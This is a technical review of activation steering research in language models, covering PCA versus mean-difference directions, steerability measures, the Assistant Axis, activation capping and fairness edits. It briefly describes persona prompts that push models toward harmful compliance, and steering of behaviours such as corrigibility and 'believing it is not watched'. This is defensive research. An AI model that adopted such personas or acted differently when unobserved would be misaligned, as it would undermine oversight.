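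Strong injections of either part ruined the text, so Acharya and colleagues kept only the 13 of 30 combinations in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent. The high-variance part raised perplexity significantly more in seven of these, across four models, and the low-variance part did so in none. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8 per cent and the low-variance part by 1.8 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 383 and 223 per cent, so even the low-variance part more than tripled perplexity.

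The 1,000 per cent limit is generous, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the results. They also didn't test whether the low-variance part changes the concept as much as the whole direction does. If it changes the concept less, it is not much use, even if it disturbs the text less.

A second test only partly supported the idea that grammar is concentrated in the high-variance directions. Probes identified parts of speech better from the top tenth of the eigenvectors than from the bottom tenth in six of eight models, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. Two Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, as did both models tested on Chinese. Acharya and colleagues also limit their main claim to concepts that single words express, and leave open whether it extends to honesty, sarcasm or planning.

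### The shift after the embedding layer

Concept directions scored −0.009 at the embedding layer, before any processing. The score fell to −0.171 after the first layer and −0.295 halfway through the network, and was −0.277 at the end. The eigenvectors were the same throughout, so a change in score means the direction changed. About 60 per cent of the net shift happened in the first layer. This fits poorly with the input-space linearity hypothesis of Tian and colleagues that concept directions originate in the input and the network maintains them.

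This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the two papers study different directions. The Gini deviation locates a mean difference within the unembedding covariance, whereas the spectral principal path consists of leading singular vectors of the difference matrix. A leading singular vector and a mean difference can be perpendicular, as in the nuisance example. Tian and colleagues also allow attention in the first layer to transform the input direction before the stable path begins. A fair test would compute the leading direction of the difference matrix at every layer, including the embedding layer, for the same word pairs.

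For the same reason, a concept direction with low variance across the vocabulary can still be the leading direction of a difference matrix. Suppose the vocabulary varies mostly along the first axis, while a change of tense moves hidden states only along the second. Then (0, 1) is both the leading direction of the difference matrix for tense and the lowest-variance direction of the unembedding covariance. The low-variance result is therefore a good reason not to look for concepts among the leading directions of the whole vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence against leading directions in general.

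### Principal components against the mean difference

Im and Li compared the two ways of extracting a direction on seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and willingness to be corrected. They steered a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 and tuned the steering strength separately for each method. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour.

| Method | Average accuracy when steering towards the behaviour (per cent) | Average when steering away (per cent) |
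|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.9 | 18.3 |
| PCA of the difference vectors | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| PCA of all hidden states | 53.1 | 44.6 |
| Linear classifier | 56.9 | 28.0 |

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model chose the answer that showed the behaviour, so a good vector gives a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. The mean difference was best on every behaviour in both directions. On open questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, the mean difference was best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. Steering with PCA of the differences hardly changed these scores, and on three behaviours it changed them in the wrong direction.

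Im and Li describe centred PCA, which returns the nuisance in the opening example even when the nuisance is small. The sign reversals used by Zou and colleagues avoid this problem, so the comparison counts against their method less than it seems to. The results support the mean difference over centred PCA, but they don't show how the leading direction of an uncentred difference matrix would have performed.

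When the model already preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, adding the mean difference vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. A vector that simply represented more of the behaviour shouldn't do this. Im and Li explain that the construction of the mean difference does not specify how it should affect a state that already has the behaviour.

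Some more recent tests favour other methods over the mean difference. In *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates steering on image representations, Zou and colleagues' method was the only one to steer optimally and consistently on images with artificial watermarks, and PCA did so on images with added noise or blur. This is probably because adding a watermark or blur changes little else, so the concept dominates the variation, as in the first row of the nuisance table. Trained classifiers were better at detecting concepts in real-world images, where features occur together.

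*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations have similar effects on behaviour, always differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in a Llama model, the effects were similar even though the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54. If both vectors have a clear effect, successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the concept, but the similarity is much weaker evidence for this if both effects are weak.

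*Who Moved My Z Boson?* uses an alternative to both methods, Fisher's criterion, which selects the direction that separates the means of two classes while keeping the spread within each class small. In the nuisance example, it would select the concept axis in both cases. But it requires estimating the spread in every direction, which is difficult with 80 examples and 4,096 dimensions.

### The most prominent contrast

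The mean difference between paired prompts can also capture a nuisance feature, while the concept lies in the variation around that mean. Suppose each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", is followed by "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first leaves both the difference between the two words and a difference in truth, whose sign depends on the correct answer. If equal numbers of questions have yes and no as the correct answer, the truth component averages to zero and the mean contains only the difference between the words.

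Someone with the correct answers could reorder the pairs so that the true statement always came first, and the mean difference would then give the direction for truth. Without the answers, one can subtract the mean and hope that truth accounts for most of the remaining variation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a more elaborate method, contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that assigns the two answers probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 0 and the other close to 1. The hope was that few things besides a model's knowledge would have this structure.

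In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these requirements perfectly. They also showed that the problem occurs in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a claim that it was positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, PCA of the normalised difference vectors separated positive from negative reviews well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompt pairs and "Shed" to the rest.

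PCA now separated the prompts by their last word, and its accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50 per cent, which is chance. Contrast-consistent search gave different results depending on its random starting values, and in many runs it identified the random word with 100 per cent accuracy. This happened even though both prompts in a pair ended in the same word. Subtracting one prompt's representation from the other's would have cancelled the word's contribution if the model had simply added it to the rest, so the word must have changed how the model represented the claim about the review.

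A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt introduced as an expert. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, the examples divided mainly by Alice's opinion, but within each group the reviews still formed subgroups by sentiment. The model still represented sentiment, though it was no longer the most prominent contrast.

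In a third version, the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her view of each text, and almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search still learned her opinion. These 2023 experiments used deliberately strong distractions. For one instruction-tuned model, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view emphatically several times before the effect was equally clear. The experiments show that a direction's prominence isn't enough to establish that it matches the intended concept, though they don't show that leading directions usually miss it.

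Removing the most prominent contrast does not ensure that the next one is the intended concept. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence that a leading direction can have a recognisable meaning comes from work on the characters that chat models play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as *consultant*, *bard* and *ghost*. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged how fully each response expressed its role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't do so enough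 before averaging.

Lu and colleagues computed a vector for each role by averaging the middle-layer hidden states over the responses. Some roles had separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors. They subtracted the overall mean before running PCA, which makes sense because they wanted to find how roles differ rather than what they share.

The first component ran from roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at one end to *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to those of the other two models.

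Lu and colleagues then checked their interpretation with data they hadn't used to compute the component. They recorded the models' internal states while the models answered the same questions without a role. On the first component, these states lay within 3 per cent of one end of the range the roles covered, while on the next nine they lay between 27 and 50 per cent of the way in from the nearest end. The first component therefore seems to measure how close a model is to its default character, the helpful assistant.

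Much of this success comes from the experiment's design. All the roles answered the same questions, and averaging over hundreds of responses removed most of the variation in topic and wording, leaving mainly the differences between characters. The components of this persona space accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in ordinary chat responses, so PCA on ordinary activations might have produced a different first component.

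For their main interventions, Lu and colleagues used a mean difference they call the Assistant Axis, which is the model's average state in its default character minus the average of the full role-play vectors. Its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two directions were related but could be as much as 45 degrees apart. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. With this steering, Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, and it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering with the first principal component had similar effects.

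They also used the axis to limit how far a model can drift from its default character. If v is the unit vector along the axis and τ is a threshold, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 2, if a state's component along v is −1, adding 3v raises the component to 2. A state with a component of 5 stays the same. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although here it sets a minimum. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

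Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same kind of request without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these measures, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new prompts.

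Capping along the first principal component was less effective than capping along the mean difference. The principal component also failed to distinguish the assistant in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, because the default state didn't lie at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the mean difference for repeating the work in other models. Even in the best case for leading directions, the principal component was most useful for discovering the concept, and a labelled contrast was safer once they knew what to look for.

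A direction's name also has to be no broader than the evidence supports. The further a role took Qwen from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it answered a later harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But *angel* and *demon* lie at similar distances from the assistant, and *demon* led to more harmful answers. "Distance from the default assistant" therefore describes the axis better than "harmfulness" does.

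### When a direction deserves a concept's name

A leading direction has earned a concept's name if it meets five conditions:

1. **The inputs isolate the concept.** They should hold topic, wording and length constant, or vary them so widely that they average out. The name should always come with the matrix, the layer and the set of inputs.
2. **Labels confirm the direction.** Labelled examples that played no part in finding it should fall on the expected sides. For matched pairs, the direction should also have a high cosine with the mean difference, and nearly all the difference vectors should point the same way along it.
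3. **It survives a competing contrast.** Adding a random word or someone else's opinion to the prompts, independently of the concept, should leave the direction tracking the concept.
4. **It beats a random direction.** Random vectors of the same length, tested in the same model, show how much of a score or a steering effect has nothing to do with the concept.
5. **The name fits better than its rivals.** Examples that separate the concept from its close relatives, as *angel* and *demon* separate distance from the assistant and harmfulness, should come out as the name predicts.

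A direction that passes in one model has to be tested again in the next, as the base version of Llama shows. Passing would justify the label as a description of what varies along the direction, but it wouldn't show that the label explains the model's behaviour. For the paths of Tian and colleagues, the easiest first check is the cosine between each layer's leading singular vector and that layer's mean difference, which requires only the difference matrices they already have.

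## Whether a stable direction steers a model reliably

A direction that stays the same from layer to layer doesn't necessarily give control. In a model whose later layers copy the hidden state unchanged, every direction in those layers is perfectly stable, but steering along the first coordinate can still fail in four ways.

| What control requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the direction | The model computes its output from the second coordinate only, so changing the first has no effect. |
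| The effect holds on individual inputs | The first coordinate favours whichever answer has the label B, so steering backfires when the target answer is A. |
| The effect transfers to new prompts | Under a different system prompt, the early layers represent the concept along the third coordinate instead. |
| Other behaviour stays intact | The first coordinate also affects grammar, so a strong push ruins the text. |

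In the last case, stability makes matters worse, because the layers carry the damage to the output as faithfully as the intended change.

A direction doesn't have to be stable to steer a model, either. If every layer rotated the hidden state by 30 degrees, a direction would be perpendicular to its original orientation after three layers, but the model could still use the rotated direction to compute its output. The injected vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* behaved somewhat like this.

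A direction can also detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found linear directions for the Big Five personality traits to be effective probes but weaker steering vectors.

### Steerability as a slope

The standard measure of control is steerability, from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). Each test question in the paper has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. The model's preference is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of that answer minus the logit of the other. Tan and colleagues added the mean-difference vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the original vector, and defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to preference against strength.

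In a small example with three inputs and three evenly spaced strengths, the slope is half the difference between the last preference and the first.

| Input | Preference at −1 | At 0 | At 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The vector makes the behaviour less likely on the third input, even though the average steerability is 1. A positive slope doesn't guarantee a different answer either. The first input changes from the other answer to the target answer at a strength of 1. If its preference had started at −6, with the same slope, changing the answer would have required a strength above 3, more than twice the largest that Tan and colleagues tried.

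Steerability also depends on the length of the vector. If the model responds linearly, doubling the vector's length doubles the slope without improving the direction. Comparing two ways of finding a direction therefore requires vectors of equal length.

### Individual inputs and new prompts

Tan and colleagues applied this measure to 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions that another language model had written about a model's personality and opinions. They used 40 per cent of each dataset to build the vector and 50 per cent to test it. Their main models were Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat, which are now several generations old.

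Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and steering always shifted the model the wrong way on some inputs. In several datasets, this happened on almost half the inputs. A vector with no average effect and symmetric scatter would shift the model the wrong way on half of them, so these vectors gave essentially no control over the direction of the change. Tan and colleagues tried other layers for the worst datasets, but the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

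Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the target answer, so that the vector wouldn't just represent "A" or "B". Models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Suppose a vector raises the preference for the behaviour by 0.5 and the preference for the letter B by 1.5. The preference for the target answer then rises by 2 when that answer is B and falls by 1 when it is A. The average effect is 0.5, even though the preference falls on half the inputs. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others.

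Tan and colleagues changed the prompts to test whether steering vectors transfer between settings. For the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", for example, they told the model that it was or wasn't being watched, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. They used a vector from one setting to steer in another. If the transferred vector has a steerability of 0.8 and the new setting's own vector has a steerability of 1, the relative steerability is 0.8.

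Datasets that steered well under the original prompts mostly steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, especially for Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.46). This is still awkward, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

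The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This is encouraging because testing a dataset on one model gives some indication of how steerable it will be in another, but the pattern doesn't hold for every steering method.

### Results across 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods uses a mean-difference or principal direction, so the results are only indirect evidence about those directions. But they show how much a method's apparent success can depend on the few models its inventors tried.

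Two of the methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Such a prompt might show a model a few pairs such as *accept* and *accepted* before asking for the past tense of another verb. A task vector is the hidden state from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the hidden state of a prompt without them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the hidden state instead. Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods with that of a five-example prompt on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation.

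| Method | Reached half the accuracy of the five-example prompt (per cent of model and task combinations) | Reached 90 per cent of it | Matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic, because they come from the best layer for each combination of model and task. That layer varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a small number of attention heads carry a task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it combined 128 heads. Further training after the initial phase made function vectors work better on average and task vectors worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' architectures that explained the differences.

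The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the word probabilities from a late layer with those from an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7B Llama model from 26 to 32 per cent, left Llama 3 8B at 32 per cent and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39 per cent. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. But in the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the layers gave little information about which answer was true.

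Tian and colleagues measured the spectral principal path in four language models, which is enough to show that the geometry isn't peculiar to one of them. But four models are too small a sample to show that steering along the path is reliable, because even if it worked in all four, it could still fail in many others.

### Agreement among the difference vectors

Steering may not be reliable everywhere, so Braun tested whether the activations used to build a vector can predict where it will work. He used Llama 2 7B chat and 36 of the same datasets, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 questions. At layer 13, he measured the cosine between each difference vector and their mean. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. The share of such inputs ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets and was about a third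 overall.

Braun's data on vector lengths indicate how closely the difference vectors agreed in direction. In the most steerable datasets, the average difference vector was about twice as long as the mean vector, which serves as the steering vector. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long. The difference vectors' projections onto the mean's direction average to the mean's length. Since the lengths within a dataset were fairly similar, the average cosine between the difference vectors and the mean must have been about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even where steering worked best, a typical difference vector was about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

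This kind of agreement is related to the spectral gap but distinct from it. The gap ratio of the difference matrix is at least the length of the mean divided by the largest standard deviation of the difference vectors along any one direction. If the difference vectors all had the same length and a cosine of 0.9 with the mean, the ratio would be at least 2.1. At a cosine of 0.5, this bound doesn't guarantee a gap. A large gap doesn't guarantee agreement either, as the earlier example of formality showed. Braun's result is therefore evidence that agreement predicts control, but not necessarily that the spectral gap does.

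Braun's second predictor was how well the two classes separate along the steering direction. He projected the states for both answers onto that direction and divided the distance between the two means by the typical standard deviation within a class. This score also rose with steerability. Intuitively, if the two classes form separate clusters, a shift by the mean difference moves most states from one cluster to the other, but if they overlap widely, a state's position along the direction is only weakly related to the behaviour.

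Braun built seven vectors for each behaviour, each from a different kind of training prompt. The prompts varied in whether they included an explicit instruction, five worked examples, or the answer at the end. The cosines between these seven vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the rest, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs.

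Instructions and worked examples made the difference vectors agree much more closely. With an instruction and no answer in the prompt, a vector built from only 10 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. This is because every positive prompt in a dataset contains the same instruction and every negative prompt contains its opposite, so each subtraction retains the same difference in wording. But the extra agreement didn't make steering more reliable, and an almost perfectly reproducible vector can still fail on a third of the inputs.

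This weakens the case that agreement causes reliable steering. Agreement seems to help predict reliability when only the behaviour changes and the prompt format stays the same, but increasing agreement by changing the format doesn't make steering more reliable. A shared instruction could presumably widen the spectral gap in the same way, so the same caution applies to it. However, Braun tested all the vectors on a single prompt format, which may have favoured vectors built from similar prompts.

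### The signal-to-noise ratio

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested several predictors on newer models. They used two models each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

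Here μ is the mean-difference vector, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positive and negative states. The trace, Tr, adds up the variances in all dimensions. Suppose μ is (3, 0) and each class has a variance of 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The ratio is 9 / (3 + 3) = 1.5. Noise along a third axis with a variance of 6 in each class would reduce the ratio to 0.5. Braun's measure of separation would stay at 3, because it uses only the variance along the steering direction.

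Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to 58 per cent of the variance. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The correlation was still 0.74 after removing average differences between datasets, so the ratio also helps to choose a layer for a given behaviour. Braun's measure of agreement predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 within single models. The number of dimensions that the difference vectors occupy was a poor predictor. These results make it much less likely that Braun's findings are specific to Llama 2.

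Vector length may account for part of the correlation. The numerator of the ratio is the squared length of μ, and steerability is the slope per multiple of the same vector, so a longer vector tends to score higher on both even if its direction is no better. Length isn't the whole explanation, because when Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets, the full ratio generally predicted better, except for one Qwen model. But the steering vectors still differed in length, and this may matter. In the experiments in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), data with larger gaps between right and wrong answers produced vectors with stronger average effects, and giving the vectors equal lengths removed much of the difference.

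Bhattarai and Alhanai also asked why the ratio works. They generated artificial activations containing one true concept direction and many overlapping noise features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Over 6,000 runs, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of active noise features and almost zero with how much the features could overlap. They infer that a high ratio indicates the data have revealed the true direction.

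This is correct for their artificial data, but it follows almost directly from how they generated the data. The noise features had the same distribution in both classes, so only sampling error could pull μ away from the true direction. If the noise is independent across n pairs, the squared length of that error is about (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻) / n. The cosine π between μ and the true direction is then roughly given by

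π² ≈ 1 − 1 / (n × SNR)

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71 and a ratio of 0.05 gives about 0.97, so we should expect a high rank correlation. The simulation also leaves out nuisances that differ consistently between the two classes, such as formality. These can raise the ratio while turning μ away from the concept. The ratio can reveal too few examples or too much noise, but not whether the examples isolate the intended concept.

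### A contrary result

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no relationship between separation and steering success. Across 50 behaviours, the correlations between the size of the difference between positive and negative activations and the average strength of the behaviour in the steered output were close to zero. With 50 data points, a correlation near 0.76 is unlikely to have been missed by chance.

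However, the two results concern different quantities. Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the squared difference by the scatter within each class, whereas *What Can We Actually Steer?* uses the size of the difference. The outcomes also differ, because steerability measures how much the model's preference changes, while an average score for steered output also includes what the model would have done without steering. A polite model may score highly for politeness even if the steering vector has no effect. Preferences between two fixed answers also may not predict what a model writes freely. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions and didn't measure fluency.

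Until someone computes both predictors and both outcomes for the same vectors, the safest reading is that the signal-to-noise ratio predicts the average response to steering on multiple-choice questions. The evidence doesn't justify using the ratio to decide whether a vector will work in an open-ended conversation.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable inputs

Even a perfect predictor of the average wouldn't say which inputs will fail. For small strengths, steering along v changes the preference on input i by about

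α gᵢ · v

where α is the strength and gᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which a change of the hidden state would raise the preference most for that input. The average effect depends on the average gradient. The gradients of single inputs can differ widely around it, and they depend on the later layers and the rest of the prompt. The activations used to build v contain no direct information about either.

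Suppose the steering effects within a dataset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the average effect is 2, about 2 per cent of inputs move the wrong way. If it is 0.2, about 42 per cent do. A good predictor can use activations to distinguish these two datasets and so predict how many inputs will fail in each, but it can't identify which ones.

Braun compared steering vectors trained on different types of prompts. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effects across datasets had a correlation above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was also easy to steer with the other. Across individual inputs, the correlations were much more mixed and some were negative, so two vectors for the same behaviour could have similar average effects but fail on different inputs.

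*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction between the source data and the target question. How clearly the source data separate the answers affects the steering vector's length and consistency, while the alignment at the target question predicts which answer gains more. The cylindrical hypothesis of Gao and colleagues also attributes steering failures to properties of the individual input. If either is right, better training data alone won't make a constant vector reliable, and a practical system needs some check when the vector is applied.

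Anyone with access to the activations can also compute gradients for a known pair of answers, and so could estimate gᵢ · v for each input before steering. A negative value would suggest that steering is likely to backfire, at least at low strengths. Open conversation has no fixed pair of answers, so one would first need a way to score the behaviour in the text.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Comparisons between steering and simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour give mixed results. The published comparisons that Wehner and colleagues collected tended to favour representation engineering, but other tests, including the one in *The Geometry of Conceptors*, favoured the alternatives. Da Silva and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025) as finding that features from sparse autoencoders steer less effectively than simple baselines such as prompting. Gao and colleagues took the concepts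 for their experiments from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench. Da Silva and colleagues also compared task vectors with prompting themselves, and the five-example prompt usually did better.

The comparisons use different tasks and different kinds of vector, so they don't establish a general ranking. They do mean that when an instruction or a few examples would work, a steering vector needs some other advantage to be worth using.

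Steering does have some advantages over prompting. A vector takes up no space in the prompt, and one can vary its strength continuously. Panickssery and colleagues introduced the mean-difference method that Braun tested, as did Tan and colleagues. Braun reports that Panickssery's group could combine the method with system prompts and fine-tuning. At moderate strengths, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points, but large strengths damaged the text. Steering may therefore be more useful as an addition to prompting than as a replacement.

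Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect can vary with the input, whereas adding a vector shifts every state by the same amount. Braun describes this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A constant shift is easy to estimate from a few hundred examples but may be too simple for the behaviour. A flexible transformation can represent more complicated changes but may fit accidents of the training examples and fail on new ones.

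Some methods lie between the two. MiMiC (Singh and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the state by a matrix and then adds a vector, so that the transformed states match the target states in mean and covariance. Suppose that, along one axis, the states without the behaviour have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target states, which have the behaviour, have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding the mean difference moves a state at −4 to −1, which is four standard deviations below the target mean. MiMiC halves the state before adding 3, which moves it to 1, only two standard deviations below. ReFT (Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by training a small adapter that edits a few dimensions of the hidden state depending on its current value.

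Such methods could reduce failures that come from starting at different places along an axis. But they no longer provide one vector that people can inspect and name, which is much of the appeal of a single direction. They also can't correct a contrast that mixes tense with formality.

### A test of the spectral principal path

None of the studies described so far steers along a spectral principal path as Tian and colleagues define it. The reading vectors of Zou and colleagues come closest, but those experiments didn't measure whether more stable directions gave better control. Testing this would take fairly little work, because it needs only activations that existing studies already collect.

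A test could use two of the models in which Tian and colleagues measured the path, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the 36 datasets that Braun used. For each dataset, it would compute the vectors from 250 pairs, choose the layer and strength using a separate set of questions, and measure the results on 500 new questions. Braun found that about 150 pairs give a stable mean difference for most datasets. The leading singular vector may need more, so the test should also report the cosine between the leading singular vectors computed from random halves of the data.

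At each layer, the experiment would compare four directions:

| Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Leading right singular vector of the uncentred difference matrix | The spectral principal path itself |
| Mean difference | The usual method |
| Leading direction after shuffling the pairs | Shows what the matched pairs contribute |
| Random direction | Shows the effect of a disturbance of that size |

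All the vectors need the same length. Tan and colleagues avoided PCA partly because it returns unit vectors, whose strength must then be tuned separately. They also cite an earlier finding that PCA gives nearly the same direction as the mean difference. The singular vector also needs a sign, which can be chosen to match the mean difference.

If the two directions nearly coincide, however, they will have nearly the same effect, so a tie won't show which method is better. Datasets where the directions differ by more than, say, 30 degrees are the informative ones. In these datasets, the leading direction may reflect scatter in the difference vectors, as in the formality example, or it may be less sensitive than the mean to a few unusual pairs. Researchers should report the angle for every dataset and analyse those with large angles separately.

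Besides the average slope, the study should record the share of inputs that each direction moves the wrong way, separately for target answers labelled A and B. It should repeat the measurement under changed system prompts, and have the model write free text to check for the behaviour, fluency and general ability. A plain instruction should serve as a further baseline. Since questions within a dataset resemble one another, the comparison between methods should treat each dataset as one observation.

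This would show whether principal directions steer as well as mean differences, but not whether stability helps. To test that, one could take the leading direction from one layer and inject it four, eight or twelve layers later, again at the same length. If the path is as stable as the theory requires, the earlier layer's direction should work nearly as well as the later layer's own. Repeating the test with mean-difference vectors would show whether any advantage is specific to the spectral path.

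The last step is to test whether steering works better on datasets with more stable paths. For each dataset, this requires measuring the average cosine between the leading directions of adjacent layers, the gap ratio, the agreement among the difference vectors and the signal-to-noise ratio. If stability still predicted a smaller share of wrong-way inputs after accounting for agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio, that would be the first direct evidence that a stable path helps with control. If stability added nothing to those two simpler measures, practitioners could ignore the path and use them instead. If stable directions steered no better than unstable ones, the theory might still describe how information moves through a model, but it would give no reason to prefer principal directions for control.

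## Whether editing a direction makes a model fairer

Researchers who want to make a model fairer look for two kinds of direction. They find a direction for the idea of fairness by contrasting fair text with biased text. They can then read it, as Tian and colleagues did for the description of an image, or push hidden states along it. They find a direction for a protected attribute, such as gender or race, by contrasting texts about different groups, and they usually try to remove it so that the model can't use the attribute.

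Pushing a model along a fairness direction may make its answers sound more even-handed without changing whom it recommends for a job. Removing the gender direction may change the recommendations but also take away information the model needs, such as a patient's sex in a medical question.

### Measuring the outcome

Suppose a model screens 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women are qualified, and accepts exactly those people. The acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model is unfair under statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. But the model accepts every qualified man and woman, so the gap in true-positive rates is zero. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) measures fairness by the gap in true-positive rates, on the view that equal opportunity means equal treatment of people who deserve the positive outcome.

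A paired test gives the model the same résumé twice, changing only the name or pronoun, so nobody has to judge who is qualified. If the model accepts 8 of 100 résumés only with a woman's name and 5 only with a man's, the net gap is 3 points, but the name changed the decision on 13 résumés. With 8 changes each way, the gap would be zero even though the name changed 16 decisions. A full report would therefore give both the net gap and the number of changed decisions.

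### Debiased word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They found gender stereotypes in the vectors, such as the analogy in their title that man is to *computer programmer* as woman is to *homemaker*. To find a gender direction, they took principal components of the differences between the vectors of paired words such as *she* and *he*. According to *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), Bolukbasi and colleagues then subtracted each word's component along that direction.

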